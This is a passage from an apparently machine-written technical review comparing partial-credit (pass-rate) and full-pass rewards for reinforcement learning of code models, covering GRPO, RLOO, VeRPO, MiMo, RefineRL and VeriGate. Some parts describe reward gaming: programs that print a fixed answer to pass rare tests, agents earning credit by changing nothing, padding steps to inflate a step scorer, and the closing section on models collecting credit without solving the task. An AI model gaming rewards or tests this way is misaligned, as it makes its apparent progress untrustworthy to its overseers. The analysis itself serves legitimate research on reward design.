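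Li and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of a pass-rate reward, which gives credit for the fraction of tests passed, with a full-pass reward, which requires passing every test. In their main setting, the model trained on the pass-rate reward improved faster at first, but by the end of training it was no better at solving new problems than the model trained on the full-pass reward.

### Two rewards, everything else equal

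The training set had 3,521 Python problems. Of these, 2,641 came from LeetCodeDataset, a collection of exercises from an interview-practice website, and 880 came from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems. The test set had 403 newer problems from the same two sources.

Of the three base models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B reason at length before they answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and sixteen attempts per problem, or about 786,000 programs in total. Each training problem came up about fourteen times per run. Training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the learning rate and other settings were the same for both rewards.

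All three models trained with GRPO. For the DeepSeek model, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts in its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other N − 1 rewards) / (N − 1)

RLOO's advantage equals N/(N − 1) times the attempt's distance from the group average, so RLOO is nearly GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Each batch of attempts was used for only one update, so GRPO's other mechanisms had no effect and the two algorithms differed only in the advantage formula.

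| Model and algorithm | pass@1, full-pass reward | pass@1, pass-rate reward | pass@16, full-pass reward | pass@16, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

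With one attempt per problem, models trained on the two rewards scored almost the same in three of the four comparisons, and the full-pass model scored 2.2 points higher in the fourth. With sixteen attempts, the full-pass models scored higher in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The models trained on partial credit seem to have solved a slightly narrower range of problems.

With sixteen samples per problem, pass@16 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once, so a difference of two points is eight test problems. In the main setting, the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the two trained models disagreed on 23 test problems. The model trained on the full-pass reward solved 15 of them, and the other model solved eight. If a fair coin had decided each disagreement, a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time. All four comparisons lean the same way, which is better evidence,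 although they share their test problems and two of them share a base model.

The two models' results matched even more closely on the training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774, so their results matched on 97% of the set. Of the other 97 problems, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45.

Those 774 failures matter most to the warm-up idea because only partial credit gives an update on a problem that the model never solves. Each problem got about 223 attempts over a whole run. Even so, the model solved only about fifty problems under the pass-rate reward that it never solved under the full-pass reward, and it solved about as many only under the full-pass reward.

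A likely reason is that contest problems have less in common than the HAS puzzles, where progress on any puzzle helped with the others. Learning to write a program that finds shortest paths helps much less with a problem about counting subsets.

The mixed pool is also a limitation, because Li and colleagues don't break down the results by how often the untrained model solved each problem. Partial credit could have helped on problems that began at p = 0 and done slight harm on problems the model could already solve, and the averages would look much as they do.

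### Switching after 256 steps

The team also tried a warm-up, again with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. They used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the full-pass reward for the remaining 512.

In another run, they kept partial credit throughout but gave harder tests more weight. To judge difficulty, they had three models of different strength attempt every problem and recorded how often the programs passed each test, counting the stronger models' results more heavily. They then labelled roughly a third of each problem's tests easy, a third medium and a third hard. Xiaomi had used a similar reward for its MiMo model but published too little detail for them to copy it exactly.

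| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-pass throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% | 232 of 403 |
| Pass-rate throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% | 224 of 403 |
| Pass-rate, harder tests weighted more | 40.4% | 55.3% | 223 of 403 |
| Pass-rate for 256 steps, then full-pass | 40.6% | 57.8% | 233 of 403 |

The last column is derived from pass@16. A separate count in the paper's appendix gives 231 for the first row. The weights made no useful difference, since the weighted run ended half a point or less below the ordinary pass-rate run on both measures.

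The run that switches from partial credit to the full-pass reward has the same pass@1 as the run that uses the full-pass reward alone, and nearly the same pass@16. One explanation is that partial credit narrows the range of solutions the model produces, and the full-pass phase restores that range without improving on what the full-pass reward achieves alone. This would fit the analysis by Shang and colleagues, in which common half-right answers crowd out rare correct ones, since half-right programs earn nothing after the switch.

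The numbers are too small to establish this. The run with the switch solved nine more test problems than the pass-rate run and one more than the full-pass run. If the switch and pass-rate runs had different results on 23 problems, as in the comparison above, the split would be 16 to 7. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

That calculation covers only the variation from the choice of test questions. Training again with a different random seed would add more, and Li and colleagues report one result per reward with no repeats. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about one billion parameters on school mathematics problems with four variants of GRPO, and two seeds of the same variant ended between 0.2 and 1.8 points apart. Compared with those differences, a gap of 2.2 points in breadth is suggestive, but a gap of 0.3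 points in pass@1 is not evidence of a difference.

The conclusion that the warm-up gave no large gain is much safer, because a jump like the one on the HAS puzzles would be obvious with any seed. But the warm-up had little room to help here. The full-pass reward worked from the first step, so the warm-up could at best save time, and by step 768 the time it saved no longer made a visible difference. The team tried only one switch point, so the run doesn't show whether an earlier or later switch would have done better.

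### Which way does an update point?

To find out why the additional signal didn't lead to more solved problems, Li and colleagues examined individual updates. They took an early checkpoint from the pass-rate run and chose problems on which all sixteen attempts had failed, since partial credit should help most there. The procedure for each problem was:

1. Have DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, write solutions, and keep one that passes every test. If it finds none, drop the problem.
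2. Calculate the log-probability that the model in training gives to this reference program.
3. Apply one small GRPO update to the model, using only the sixteen failed attempts and their pass rates.
4. Calculate the log-probability of the reference program again, and subtract the first value.

The result, Δ, is positive if the update made the reference program, which is known to be correct, more likely. This program is only a point of comparison, and the model never trained on it in the actual run.

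For most of the 392 remaining problems, the pass-rate update from the failed attempts alone left Δ very close to zero, hardly better than no update. The team then repeated the update after adding a seventeenth attempt to the group, a reworded version of the reference program with a reward of 1. Δ was then noticeably more positive under both the pass-rate and full-pass rewards.

A little algebra shows how sixteen non-zero advantages can add up to almost nothing. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

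Δ ≈ η · (A₁·c₁ + A₂·c₂ + … + A₁₆·c₁₆)

where cᵢ measures how much making attempt i more likely also makes the reference program more likely. An attempt contributes positively if it has a positive advantage and pulls the reference program up with it, and negatively if it has a positive advantage and pulls the reference program down. When the team applied the attempts one at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems, many groups contained contributions of both signs. Li and colleagues call this gradient conflict.

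A result near zero after one step can still reflect a meaningful change, because they divided Δ by the length of the program, and small changes per token add up. If a program has 300 tokens and each becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole program becomes 35% more likely. They acknowledge that a single step can't show whether such gains accumulate over hundreds of updates or just fluctuate. A similar test might well have given a discouraging result during the HAS warm-up too.

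The seventeenth attempt is also a very demanding comparison, because reinforcing a reworded copy of a program is bound to make the original more likely. Neither reward could have produced that update in practice, because the model hadn't written the program. And the landmark is only one of many correct programs, so an update could bring the model closer to a different solution without changing Δ.

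### A slow program that passes 84% of its tests

One of the contest problems shows how the signs can be wrong. The input is a grid of whole numbers, and the program must replace each number with the remainder when the product of all the others is divided by 12345.

A good solution multiplies the product of the numbers before each entry by the product of the numbers after it, rather than dividing by the entry. For the row 2, 3, 4, the products before are 1, 2, 6 and the products after are 12, 4, 1, which gives 12, 8, 6. The solution can take remainders as it multiplies, so the numbers stay small however large the grid is.

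One attempt instead multiplied the entire grid together and divided the result by each entry. It had to keep the full product because dividing after taking the remainder gives wrong answers. For 100,000 nine-digit numbers, that product has more than 800,000 digits, and dividing it 100,000 times takes far too long. The program still passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time. Another attempt used a more promising method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests.

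Under the pass-rate reward, the slow program can therefore get the larger advantage, although a programmer trying to pass every test would discard it and fix the other one. The full-pass reward treats both as failures.

To estimate how common such cases are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed attempts on all 392 problems with the reference programs and sort the attempts by type of error. They counted an attempt as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to suit the tests.

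Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both helpful and harmful attempts. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the harmful attempt with the highest pass rate scored above the best helpful one. A sign conflict, in which at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while at least one helpful attempt had a negative one, appeared in 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%).

The best harmful attempt scored higher than the best helpful one in 36.5% of mixed groups, and the same or lower in the other 63.5%. On this evidence, pass rate gives some indication of closeness, but a weak one.

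The 57.4% figure overstates the problem, because a group counts as a sign conflict even if only one attempt on each side has an advantage with the wrong sign. Suppose a group has five helpful and five harmful attempts, and each advantage has the right sign 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake among five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so about 45% of such groups would have a mistake on both sides and count as sign conflicts. Their combined update would still usually point the right way.

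The figure also depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and with three other sets of instructions:

| Judge | Groups with a sign conflict | Mixed groups where the best harmful attempt scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original instructions | 57.4% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, attempt's pass rate hidden | 41.9% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, strong evidence required for "harmful" | 21.7% | 32.2% |
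| GPT-5.4, original instructions | 23.0% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.4, all four sets of instructions | 21.5–26.6% | 28.8–37.4% |

They conclude that neither finding depends on a particular judge or prompt. This is fair for the ranking errors in the last column, but the rate of sign conflict fell by more than half when they changed the judge, and by a quarter when they stopped giving DeepSeek-R1 the number of tests an attempt had passed. They also do not report whether the attempts labelled harmful were the ones that lowered the reference program's probability in the probe, which would have connected the two analyses.

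In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resolve issues in real software projects, and one of their examples needs no judge. The issue, in the Python data library pandas, required adding warnings when someone uses any of three outdated classes, removing those classes from a module's public names, and keeping an existing function working. Three tests cover the warnings, one covers the names and one covers the function. Another four tests passed on every attempt.

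One attempt got only the warnings right and passed seven of the nine tests. Another got the names and the function right and passed six. Because three of the tests cover the warnings, the first attempt receives a higher pass-rate reward, even though it got one of the three behaviours right and the second got two.

### Do near misses fare better under the full-pass reward?

Penalizing a nearly correct program can be harmful. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) explains this mathematically for agents that use search tools. Training on a wrong answer with a negative advantage can also make correct answers less likely. The effect is stronger when the answers are more alike, because the model represents them in similar ways.

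But the full-pass reward also discourages near misses whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO's updates from wrong answers often leave correct answers barely more likely after training, and sometimes less likely.

The harm from the full-pass reward therefore occurs in groups that contain a success. Li and colleagues looked for sign conflicts only in groups without a success, so their analysis can explain why partial credit adds little in those groups, but not why the pass-rate runs ended with a slightly lower pass@16.

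### One extra test, full-size advantage

GRPO also pays no attention to how large a difference in reward is. Suppose four programs face fifty tests. Three pass 25 and the fourth passes 26, so their rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.00866, which gives the fourth program an advantage of 0.015 / 0.00866 = 1.73. A complete solution among three programs that pass nothing gets exactly the same:

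| Rewards in the group | GRPO: best program | GRPO: each of the others | RLOO: best program | RLOO: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.02 | −0.007 |

This is useful if the extra pass comes from real progress, but the pass may also be an accident. The time limit in these experiments was three times the running time of a known solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. A slow program can finish just within the limit on one test and exceed it slightly on the next. GRPO reinforces a program that passes by luck as strongly as it would reinforce a correct one.

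*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by treating each reward as the answer's true quality plus random error. Dividing by the standard deviation does harm when the errors are large compared with the true differences in the group. In experiments with a learned reward model, which gives dense but noisy scores, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. With sparse, exact rewards, it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards in the group. Groups of near-identical scores therefore tend to give the least reliable updates.

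A pass rate is an error-prone measure of how close a program is to a full solution, even though rerunning the same tests usually gives the same result. The division magnifies that error along with any real information in the pass rate.

The RLOO runs suggest that inflated differences were not the main thing holding the pass-rate reward back. RLOO keeps a difference of 0.02 at 0.02, so if inflation were the main problem, the pass-rate reward should have done better with RLOO than with GRPO. With RLOO, it ended at 40.8%, against 41.0% for the full-pass reward.

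The choice of algorithm did affect early training, where the pass-rate reward had a clear lead under GRPO and a much weaker one under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division lets training make the most of partial credit while full solutions are scarce. The inflation that turns one lucky test into a full-size advantage may thus also have made the fast start possible.

The same division helps the full-pass reward on hard problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups and an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√p) on each problem instead of the success rate p. The slope of that function is

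1 / √(p(1 − p))

which is about 10 at p = 0.01 and exactly 2 at p = 0.5. An improvement of one percentage point therefore counts five times as much on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time as on one that it solves half the time. GRPO already favours rare successes under the full-pass reward, which leaves partial credit less to add as soon as there are any successes at all.

### Shorter runs on similar problems

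Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) also compares these two rewards, and lists partial credit among the ideas that didn't work. The researchers trained a model with 24 billion parameters for 250 steps. With the pass-rate reward, training was faster and they discarded only a third as much data because the rewards didn't vary, but the model ended 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found the opposite. Its pass-rate run reached 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 59.2% for the full-pass run. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, and a lead at that point is consistent with the learning curves from Li and colleagues, in which partial credit was ahead early and level later. The early lead may still matter more to a developer who can only do a short run.

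Partial credit may also help when the tests themselves are faulty. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, used tests written by a language model, and about 10% of the tests they kept were still invalid. A correct program can fail such a test and get no reward under the full-pass rule. They gave a reward of 1.1 for passing every test and at most 0.1 for passing some, so a near miss scored far below a full solution. In three comparisons with Qwen3-32B, this reward scored 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on LiveCodeBench than an all-or-nothing one. The largest gain came when they skipped the check for invalid tests. All three gains are small enough for the choice of seed to matter, and the model already solved the training problems some of the time.

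### Agents that repair real software

Li and colleagues left open whether their result carries over to agents that work on whole software projects. The plain pass-rate reward did considerably worse in that setting when Xu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The agent's score fell below the untrained model's and stayed there, so they stopped the run at step 50. A version that gave harder tests a fixed extra weight also declined, and that run stopped at step 50 too.

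Most tests in such a project check that existing features still work, so an agent that changes nothing passes them. Under the pass-rate reward, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. By the end of the run, 58.3% of all positive advantage went to attempts that did not change the pass rate.

Xu and colleagues prevented the collapse by balancing the tests for old features with those for new ones, but this alone did not improve performance. Training with a reward based on the harmonic mean of the two pass rates gave 34.5% pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software issues, compared with 34.6% for the full-pass reward.

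Their own method reached 38.3%. It treats tests that pass and fail on the same attempts as one test, and gives more weight to tests that fewer distinct attempts pass. It also gives the agent's work an intermediate score whenever the agent stops to run its own tests. The new weights account for 1.2 points of the gain and the intermediate scores for the other 2.5. Each figure comes from a single training run. If this breakdown is accurate, most of the gain came from showing which part of a long attempt was good, which a single pass rate for the finished work can't do.

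*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* deals with broken features more bluntly. Its reward is the share of tests for the requested change that the agent passes, but it falls to zero if any test for existing behaviour fails, so the agent can't make up for breaking an old feature by adding new ones. After training on 1,700 tasks with this reward, a trillion-parameter model improved on all six benchmarks in the study, for example from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers didn't train a second copy on the full-pass reward, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

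## Reweighting the tests and combining both rewards in contest programming

A warm-up deals with the faults of partial credit by dropping it partway through training. Several teams have instead tried to fix those faults by changing how much each test counts, then combining partial credit with the full-pass reward for the whole run. When Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, the model did no better than with the full-pass reward. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a more elaborate version of the same idea.

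### Too many easy tests

Wang and colleagues call a test easy if the starting model passes it more than 80% of the time. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of contest problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. In two other collections, the share of such problems was 57% and 58%. As training went on, tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one, and the model makes ten attempts. Nine of them pass all the easy tests and fail the hard one, for a pass rate of 0.9. The tenth passes the hard test but only five of the easy ones, for a pass rate of 0.6. The group's average is 0.87, so training makes the tenth attempt less likely, even though it is the only one that passed the hard test.

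The five easy tests that every attempt passes add the same amount to each score, so they don't affect this comparison. The tenth attempt loses because it fails four easy tests and gains only one hard one. The odds are worse on a typical problem, because the TACO problems used for training average 104 tests.

### Weights that follow the model

The obvious repair is to make hard tests worth more. If ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass test j, Wang and colleagues first give the test the weight

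wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ)

with α = 2. A test that nobody passes has a weight of 1, and a test that everybody passes has a weight of e⁻², or 0.135. The ratio between them is therefore never more than about 7.4, so eight very easy tests still outweigh the hardest one.

The second step corrects for the number of tests. For each test, they add up how close every test's pass rate is to its own:

Nⱼ = Σₖ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρₖ)² / 2σ²)

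where σ is half the standard deviation of the pass rates. Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests about as hard as test j, including itself. The final weight is

w′ⱼ = wⱼ / (Nⱼ + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant, and a program's partial credit is the sum of the final weights of the tests it passes. A hundred tests of the same difficulty now count for about as much as one.

In the example, five easy tests have a pass rate of 1, the other four have 0.9, and the hard test has 0.1:

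| Tests | Pass rate | Difficulty weight | Similar tests | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy ones | 1.0 | 0.135 | 8.0 | 0.017 |
| Four easy ones | 0.9 | 0.165 | 7.7 | 0.021 |
| The hard one | 0.1 | 0.819 | 1.0 | 0.819 |

The nine ordinary attempts now earn 0.17 each and the tenth earns 0.90. The average is 0.24, so the tenth attempt is 0.66 above it instead of 0.27 below.

With nine easy tests, the difficulty weights alone would have been just enough to put the tenth attempt ahead. Wang and colleagues give an example where they are not enough, a problem with 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 0.95, and one hard test with a pass rate of 0.2. A program that passes the hard test and 90 easy ones earns 14.17 with difficulty weights alone. The average is 14.38 because a typical attempt passes 95 easy tests, so training still discourages the program. After the correction for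 the number of tests, it earns 0.81 against an average of 0.28.

The pass rates come from the current group, so the weights change as the model improves and take only about a tenth of a second per training step to compute. But a test that no attempt passes still has no effect, however large its weight.

A program can also pass a rarely passed test without being any closer to a correct solution. Suppose the answer to a problem is always yes or no, and most programs are too slow for the large inputs. A program that immediately prints "no" passes every large test whose answer is no, and gets a large reward because few other programs pass those tests. The weights limit this trick somewhat, because as more attempts print "no", those tests' pass rates rise and the reward for passing them shrinks.

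### Adding the full-pass reward

VeRPO uses this partial credit at the same time as the full-pass reward. An attempt can include up to four programs, with the model seeing the test results after each failure. Each program gets its own partial credit, while the full-pass reward covers the attempt as a whole. It is 0.95ᵗ if the t-th program passes everything, so a solution on the first try earns 0.95 and one on the fourth earns 0.81. The advantage of each program is

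A = A_full + β·A_partial

with β = 1. Both terms measure the distance from the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

When every attempt fails, the first term is zero and the only signal comes from partial credit. When some succeed, the first term scores them well above the rest. With raw pass rates alone, a full solution on the first try would earn 0.1 more than a program that fails one test in ten. Adding the full-pass reward raises that difference to 1.05.

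That does not remove every wrong incentive. Suppose one approach solves a problem in 30% of attempts and fails every test in the rest, while another always passes 60% of the tests. Their average pass rates are 0.3 and 0.6, so a pass-rate reward favours the second approach, which never solves the problem. Adding the full-pass reward with equal weight and no deduction for extra programs gives both approaches 0.6. Switching to the full-pass reward alone would favour the first.

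### Where the gain on CodeElo comes from

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems. The largest gain was on CodeElo, a benchmark of problems from the contest site Codeforces, where ordinary GRPO with the full-pass reward solved 31.61% and the whole method solved 40.44%. They also tried each kind of partial credit with and without the added full-pass term:

| Partial credit | Alone | With the full-pass term |
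|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.68% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.41% | 35.75% |
| Difficulty weights | 35.23% | 35.11% |
| Difficulty weights, corrected for numbers | 37.62% | 40.44% |

Raw pass rate alone did worse than ordinary GRPO, consistent with the doubts about it from the LeetCode and LiveCodeBench runs. Wang and colleagues write that difficulty weights alone also trail GRPO on the harder benchmarks, but in their results for this benchmark, the weights scored 3.6 points higher than GRPO.

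The corrected weights account for only about half of the headline gain of 8.83 points. The method in the first row uses no partial credit, yet it scores 3.07 points higher than ordinary GRPO, presumably because it leaves out the division by the standard deviation and rewards early solutions. Adding raw pass rate brings another 1.07 points, and replacing raw pass rate with the corrected weights brings the remaining 4.69.

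Even that half is uncertain because the results are inconsistent. Difficulty weights beat raw pass rate by 5.8 points when used alone but lost by 0.6 when the full-pass term was included. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the whole method gained only 2.9 points on CodeElo but 6.3 on LiveCodeBench, where the larger model gained 2.6. The method improved scores every time, but the gains vary too much for any one of them to be a good estimate.

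Under ordinary GRPO, every sample got the same reward in 60–70% of groups, so those groups gave no update. With VeRPO, the share was below 25% for most of training. Wang and colleagues warn against attributing the gain to this drop, since using raw pass rates as rewards also makes them more varied but doesn't improve the result.

In the learning curves on CodeElo, the two methods were about level for the first 50 steps, and VeRPO pulled ahead from around step 80. In the runs by Li and colleagues, partial credit led early and then lost its lead. One would expect this difference if raw pass rates stop providing useful information as tests become easy, while the corrected weights keep shifting to the tests that are still hard.

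### Scoring whole levels of difficulty

Xiaomi's report on its language model, *MiMo* (2025), describes an earlier way to stop easy tests from dominating. The method borrows its scoring from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students in which each problem is split into subtasks, each worth a set number of points. The researchers had several models attempt each problem many times, then sorted the tests into levels by how often the models' programs passed them.

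They tried two scoring schemes. In the soft scheme, each level has a fixed total, divided equally among its tests. Adding tests to a level therefore makes each test worth less, which corrects for the number of easy tests much as VeRPO does, though more coarsely. In the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all the easier ones.

If the nine easy tests form one level and the hard test another, with each level worth half the reward, the attempt that passes only the easy tests earns 0.5 under either scheme. The attempt that passes the hard test and five easy ones earns 0.78 under the soft scheme and nothing under the strict one. *MiMo* plots both schemes against training without them but gives no figures for the difference, so this section cites it for the idea and not as evidence.

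### Counting only the tests before the first failure

A reward used by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, resembles the strict scheme with every test as its own level. The checker runs the tests in order and counts how many the program passes before its first failure. If that number is k out of K tests, the reward is

r = (k / K)²

A program that fails the first test earns nothing, even if it would pass all the others, so the reward makes most sense if the later tests are harder.

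Squaring the fraction of tests passed makes each additional test worth more than the one before. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward and passing the last adds 0.19. Squaring also lowers the advantage GRPO gives to a program that passes half the tests. If three programs pass none, half and all of the tests, the unsquared rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle program has an advantage of zero. After squaring, its reward is 0.25 and its advantage is −0.39. A higher power would strengthen both effects, and an extremely high one would effectively be the full-pass reward.

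Fu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-2507 with three rewards and tested it on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems from different months:

| Reward | Late 2024 to January 2025 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Full-pass | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| k / K | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| (k / K)² | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The squared reward beat the full-pass reward by about 6 points on both sets. Roughly two thirds of that gain came from giving partial credit, and the rest from squaring it.

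The full-pass reward hardly improved the model here, so it was easy to beat. The training data may be one reason. Fu and colleagues wanted the model to learn to correct its own work, so to the original 4,500 problems they added about 4,200 prompts that each contained a program the model had written earlier. Most of these programs were wrong, so the model had already failed once on many of the prompts, and a full-pass reward is likely to be zero for the whole group on such prompts.

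The extra prompts helped, but they don't explain the advantage of the squared reward. A model trained with that reward on the original problems alone reached 66.95% and 57.96%, still better than the model trained with the full-pass reward and the extra prompts. No run used the full-pass reward on the original problems alone, which would have been the closest comparison with the experiments by Li and colleagues.

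The methods disagree about which attempt in the ten-test example is better. Suppose the hard test comes last and the second attempt passes the first five easy tests:

| Reward | Nine easy tests | Hard test and five easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| *MiMo*, soft scheme | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| *MiMo*, strict scheme | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.90 |

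Each answer is reasonable for some programs. The second attempt is probably closer to a full solution if it has found a fast algorithm but contains a small bug, but the first is probably closer if the second passed the hard test by luck. Both VeRPO and the squared reward improved on the full-pass reward, so favouring rare passes can't be the only reason partial credit works.

### Partial credit only where every attempt fails

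*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines the rewards differently, by choosing between them separately for each group. It is applied to mathematics, where there are no unit tests to count, and its partial credit comes from a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step of a solution.

The rule has three cases:

| Attempts in the group | Reward used |
|---|---|
| Some correct, some wrong | full-pass reward only |
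| All wrong | step scores only |
| All correct | no update |

This resembles a warm-up that ends at a different point for each problem. Nobody has to choose the switching step, and partial credit returns if the model stops solving a problem. But the choice of reward depends on chance in sampling as well as on the problem. If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight will still contain no correct solution.

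For an all-wrong group, Agrawal and colleagues credit each step with its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

They then subtract the average of these sums over every step in the group and divide by the standard deviation. A step gets more credit if good steps follow it. Adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, doesn't change the normalized values, which rules out one way of gaming the scorer.

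It leaves others open. The sums also depend on length, so a model could gain by writing more steps. Six mediocre steps scored 0.5 each give the first step a total of 3.0, while three good steps scored 0.9 each give it only 2.7.

The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set, and 39.9% still had no success after one pass through the data with GRPO. The rule therefore affects a large part of training. These are the results for that model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

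| Training signal | Always on | Only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step credit | 21.7% | 27.8% |

In the first column, the step scores replace the full-pass reward entirely. GRPO with the full-pass reward alone averaged 24.8%. Both methods scored below that in the first column, and above it when step scores were used only in all-wrong groups. This restriction made more difference than the choice of method, which suggests that the main danger was letting unreliable step scores override a reliable checker.

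Compared with the full-pass reward, the step scores raised average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The gains that Agrawal and colleagues report, about 20% and 12%, look larger because they appear to be averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. Most of the 12% comes from one competition, AIME 2024, where the larger model solved three of the 30 problems instead of two. Dr. GRPO, which changes the normalisation and uses no partial credit, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, so the step scores helped little more than that simple change did.

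It is also unclear how well the step scores work on the problems they are meant for. In the main runs, the share of problems without a success fell faster than under GRPO. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained only on the 2,969 MATH problems that still had no success after one pass, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero with every method. Their method still helped more with easier mathematics than the full-pass reward did. After training on the same hard problems, the model scored 35.0% on the test set MATH-500 with their method and 20.0% with the full-pass reward.

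Agrawal and colleagues added the two rewards together throughout training, as VeRPO does, and tried several weights from 0 to 1 for the full-pass reward. They found no consistent improvement and some losses. The quality of the partial credit may explain the difference from VeRPO, since a step scorer makes mistakes that unit tests don't, and adding the full-pass reward only partly offsets them.

The same rule would be easy to apply to unit tests by using pass rates only in groups without a full solution. Partial credit would then not reinforce near misses when the group contains a full solution. However, the rule would not fix the conflicting updates that Li and colleagues found in all-wrong groups, because partial credit would still apply there.

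### Why did simpler weights make no difference?

The weights that Li and colleagues used may have been too crude, because for most problems they labelled a fixed third of the tests hard. If 95 of a problem's 100 tests are easy, this rule still labels about 33 tests hard, unless many pass rates are exactly tied, and at least 28 of those are easy. If the problems resemble those in TACO, a large part of the extra weight went to tests that the model already passed.

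The labels also partly reflected what was hard for stronger models, and they never changed during training. VeRPO's weights reflect what is hard for the current model, although they are noisy with ten attempts per problem. Li and colleagues note another limitation, which is that they used the same training settings for every reward.

The set-ups also differ in the number of programs allowed per attempt, which seems to matter. Averaged over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the full-pass reward by 3.12 points when the model could write up to four programs, but by only 1.26 when it was trained and tested with one. Li and colleagues allowed only one, and a gain of about a point could easily disappear in the variation between runs. With several programs, partial credit can also show which of them made progress, whereas the full-pass reward treats them all alike. That can't be the whole explanation,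 because raw pass rates provide the same information and added only about a point on CodeElo.

Normalisation matters less. When Wang and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, their method's score on CodeElo fell from 40.44% to 38.05%, still well above that of ordinary GRPO.

The results from Fu and colleagues are the strongest reason to look beyond these two differences. They trained on one program per attempt, divided by the standard deviation and added no separate full-pass term, as Li and colleagues did, yet partial credit still beat the full-pass reward by 4 to 6 points. Their reward counted the tests differently, and nearly half of their prompts included an earlier program, so either could be responsible. The two studies differ most clearly in how well the full-pass reward worked. For Fu and colleagues, it raised the model's score by less than two points, and under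 GRPO on the TACO problems it gave no update for most groups. In the runs by Li and colleagues, it matched or beat partial credit by the end.

The choice of training problems may therefore matter more than the exact weights, because partial credit can help more where full solutions are scarce. The number of tests doesn't explain the difference, since the LeetCode and TACO problems both have about 100 each. None of these studies tried both its improved reward and the full-pass reward on an easy and a hard set of problems, and none tested whether the two rewards work better together or one after the other.

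## Rewards for code that merely runs: models that collected partial credit without solving the task

Some teams have also rewarded models for code that runs without crashing. Unlike a pass rate, this reward doesn't depend on correct outputs, so a program can earn it without attempting the task. It still seems like a sensible first step for a model that makes basic mistakes in a programming language.

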